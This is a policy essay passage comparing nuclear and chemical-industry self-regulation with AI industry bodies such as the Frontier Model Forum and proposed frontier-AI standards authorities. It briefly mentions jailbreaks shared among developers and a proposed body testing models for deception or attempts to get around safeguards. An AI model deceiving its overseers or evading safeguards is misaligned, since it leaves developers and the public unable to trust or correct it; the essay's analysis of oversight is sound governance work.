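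The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year, and every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. The standard account is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the executives' belief that one more accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The companies also shared financial risk, because federal law requires the owners of all the other reactors to help pay if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

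Roughly every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The inspectors watch people work, interview them and look for weaknesses in how managers run the plant. Some inspectors are on loan from other utilities, so they also take ideas back to their own employers. The institute then grades the plant from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. It keeps the grades from the public, but its president shows the utilities' chief executives how everyone did at an annual meeting. A bad grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when setting them.

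The institute is backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine an operator or close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, mentions that the institute had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

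Peer pressure sometimes needed the regulator's backing to work. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's leadership, and its top executives soon left.

In 1980 the typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year. By the late 1990s it did so less than once. The country's reactors produced 56% of their potential output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

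It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Some of the later gains had another cause. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that reactors produced about 10% more after electricity markets opened to competition and a few companies bought many of the plants. Inspections also missed problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid over a period of years when both the institute and the commission were visiting the plant.

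### A code without an iron fist

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In polls, most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox date the code to October 1989, but the association, now the American Chemistry Council, gives 1988 in its *Responsible Care Overview*.

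The code contained more than 100 management practices, covering matters from emergency planning to customer safety, but set no targets. For example, it required members to reduce waste continually but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but at the time of the study it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

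Such a scheme could still work if laggards felt ashamed in front of their peers, managers came to see pollution differently, or members taught one another cheaper ways to cut it. The association held thousands of meetings a year where any of this could have happened. But a code can also hide poor performers. If outsiders can't tell which members are making an effort, a dirty company gets the same credit as a clean one and has less reason to clean up.

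To find out which happened, King and Lenox used the emissions data that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data cover 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 companies in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these companies owned about a third of the facilities.

Simply adding up pounds of emissions would treat arsenic like rubbing alcohol, so the researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it is. The weight is one divided by the quantity that a company must report if it spills it:

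*E* = Σ *eᵢ* / *qᵢ*

where *eᵢ* is the number of pounds of chemical *i* that a facility emits and *qᵢ* is the reportable quantity. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the first counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. King and Lenox then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit that year, and took the difference. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. On this measure a member could not get credit for an improvement that the whole sector was making.

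Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names, which the researchers measured by asking MBA students which names they recognised. The founding members were already dirtier, and later entrants were similar, so there was no rush of dirty companies into the programme after it began.

King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies. Members may even have improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's report on Lenox's research, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

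### Later studies disagree, up to a point

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem with data on 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a plant's owner would join partly from the characteristics of the owner's other plants. Suppose a company joins because campaigners are attacking its factories in Texas. Its factory in Ohio then comes under the code for reasons that have little to do with Ohio, so a change in that factory's pollution is more likely to have been caused by the code. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. The method fails if the company's plants share some other influence on pollution, such as a cost-cutting head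 office.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that researchers disagree about whether voluntary programmes are effective, useless or counter-productive. This disagreement may partly reflect differences between the programmes studied. The favourable studies they cite, by Khanna and Damon and by Bi and Khanna, examined a programme in which the Environmental Protection Agency itself asked companies to cut 17 chemicals by set percentages. Both studies they cite as finding a programme counter-productive examined Responsible Care, which had no such targets.

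Responsible Care does better on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimates that accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year and finds that members' plants had fewer of them. The same code, with the same lack of penalties, seems to have had opposite effects on accidents and pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Companies may have been happy to learn from one another how to prevent accidents because each gained from it directly.

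The association eventually stopped relying on self-assessment and, from 2005, required every participant to obtain certification from an independent auditor, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes. King's critique may have helped. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses the research, cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving the programme. But the auditors mainly certify that a company has the required management system, and a company with an excellent system for setting targets can still set easy ones.

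### What the chemical makers lacked

In each industry, companies had a collective reputation to protect. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations regulated their members only in industries the public saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. A bad collective reputation can explain why both industries set up schemes to police themselves, but not why the nuclear scheme seems to have worked better.

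According to King, successful programmes tend to face outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of regulation, and to have impartial checks on compliance and a forum where members can change the rules as circumstances change. Responsible Care always had the forum, but it lacked impartial checks until 2005, and no regulator was ready to act on a member's poor marks. The nuclear institute had all of these features, including a regulator ready to act.

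Competition between companies also affects how well they police themselves. In the 1980s most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a manager who showed a visiting inspector how to prevent a shutdown was not helping a competitor. Chemical makers did compete, and a company that spent heavily on pollution control had higher costs than one that didn't. But competition need not ruin a scheme backed by inspectors and a regulator. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that safety got worse at reactors whose new owners had to compete to sell their electricity. Those owners competed on price, though, and had a strong financial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns. AI developers compete on their models, so a developer that holds one back puts itself at a disadvantage.

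### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI developers have come to an industry safety body. Its six members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong. The Forum's *Our mission* explains that members' fees fund the Forum and that their representatives sit on its board.

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to publish their guidelines for evaluating risks, give evidence that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a model, support outside testing, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. But the Forum's published mandates give it no power to inspect members after admission, or to punish a member whose reviews no longer delay any models.

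Its most practical work is an agreement to share information, which the members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three kinds of material that the agreement covers:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training)
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
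- signs that a model has a dangerous ability, for example in biological weapons or hacking

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as by building it into their tests or monitoring or using it to revise their safety policies. The Forum is one of the few known channels through which competitors share safety knowledge directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It doesn't say which company adopted what, so outsiders cannot trace any practice from one company to another.

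Jailbreaks suit such an exchange because a company that learns of one can protect its own product, much as a chemical maker gains from learning how to avoid an explosion. Restraint that mainly benefits other people is harder to spread this way. Companies can learn without the Forum that a rival delayed a model, and knowing about the delay gives them no self-interested reason to delay their own.

The Forum also warns that companies will share less information if sharing it can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The nuclear institute faces the same problem, which is why it keeps its grades confidential. But the institute has gone to the regulator when a plant would not improve, and operators know it could do it again. The Forum has no comparable step to take if a member ignores a serious flaw that the others have warned it about.

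### A FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 a standards body that would go much further. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers must join to deal with the public. FINRA can fine or expel members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

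The AI body would decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks that it updates as models improve. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would work with developers on the first tests and later write its own secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to go on sale in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown. The industry would provide most of the money, but independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.

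Even in its mandatory form, Hassabis's body would have a narrower role than the nuclear institute, which studies how people run the plant. The body would mostly test a model in the last month before release, when the developer may already have been using it internally for much longer. Embedded evaluators are closer to the institute in this respect.

Musk, Altman and Nadella praised the proposal, and Axios reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Hassabis described the Trump administration's response as very positive and said he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

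A different plan followed. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

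Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

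The authority would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. It would also specify what companies must do to honour voluntary promises they have already made, which could make the independent audits in the White House Accord more concrete. In late September the working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center already does some testing but may lack the resources for more. The working group had also not set out any enforcement powers for the authority.

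The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If either took the job, someone who helped create the first safety frameworks could write the standards that replace them.

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier Model Forum | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
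| Who checks | The institute and staff from other plants | Each company checks itself | Nobody, after admission | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the authority |
| What happens to a laggard | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible referral to the regulator | Expulsion, in theory | No published penalty | Undecided |
| Government backing | A regulator that can close plants | None for the code itself | None | None at launch |
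| Who is outside | No American operator | Most chemical companies, many of them small | xAI and the Chinese developers, among others | Probably Meta and many open-source developers at first |

Without federal oversight, the companies' authority would have FINRA's structure but lack what makes brokers obey FINRA. A developer that disliked a result could release its model anyway, and the authority's founders would have to either ignore this or criticise a competitor in public. The authority would still be better than the original Responsible Care because it would have auditors. In July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept an earlier proposal from the companies, provided that governments and civil society took part and could enforce the outcome.

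Some critics worry instead that the authority will have too much power over the wrong people. Open-source developers could have to follow standards written by their largest competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public alarm by founding new ones.

### Does AI differ too much from both?

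The obvious objection to these comparisons is that there are only a few frontier developers, their technology changes every few months, and some of their strongest competitors are abroad. A nuclear reactor is still the same when inspectors return after two years, but an AI company might have replaced its best model several times by then.

The small number of companies should actually help. Safety spending that protects an industry's reputation benefits every company in it, but only the company that spends bears the cost. Suppose that a safeguard costs one company $10 million and is worth $100 million to the industry as a whole. A company with a share *s* of the industry gains if

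*s* × $100 million > $10 million,

which means that it needs more than a tenth of the industry. If the chemical association's roughly 180 members had been of equal size, each would have received about $560,000 for its $10 million, so none would have paid without pressure. With six equal companies, each would receive nearly $17 million, and all of them would pay. This is the economist Mancur Olson's argument about small groups, and King and Lenox use a version of it to explain why a giant like DuPont joined Responsible Care whatever the others did.

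The argument fails when restraint is expensive. If holding back a model costs a developer $1 billion in lost business, a sixth of $100 million is too little to persuade it to do so. Some of that business would also go to its competitors, a problem no nuclear utility had to worry about when it shut a reactor for repairs.

Rapid change in AI is a stronger objection to fixed tests than to inspection. Hassabis would update the tests about every three months at first. Nuclear inspectors look at habits, such as whether a company investigates warnings or lets staff raise concerns, and an AI developer's habits probably change more slowly than its models.

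Foreign competitors are the hardest part. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* finds it unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only reason Hassabis gives them is access to the American market. China has instead called for a global organisation open to every country. Market access might persuade a company that sells to American businesses, but it would matter less to one like DeepSeek that gives its model weights away. The rule could still stop American cloud companies from offering an unapproved model.

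The nuclear industry extended its self-policing scheme to rival countries. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends teams of engineers from some members to inspect the plants of others. Soviet and American operators distrusted each other as much as Chinese and American AI developers do now, but unlike the AI developers, they could not take each other's customers.
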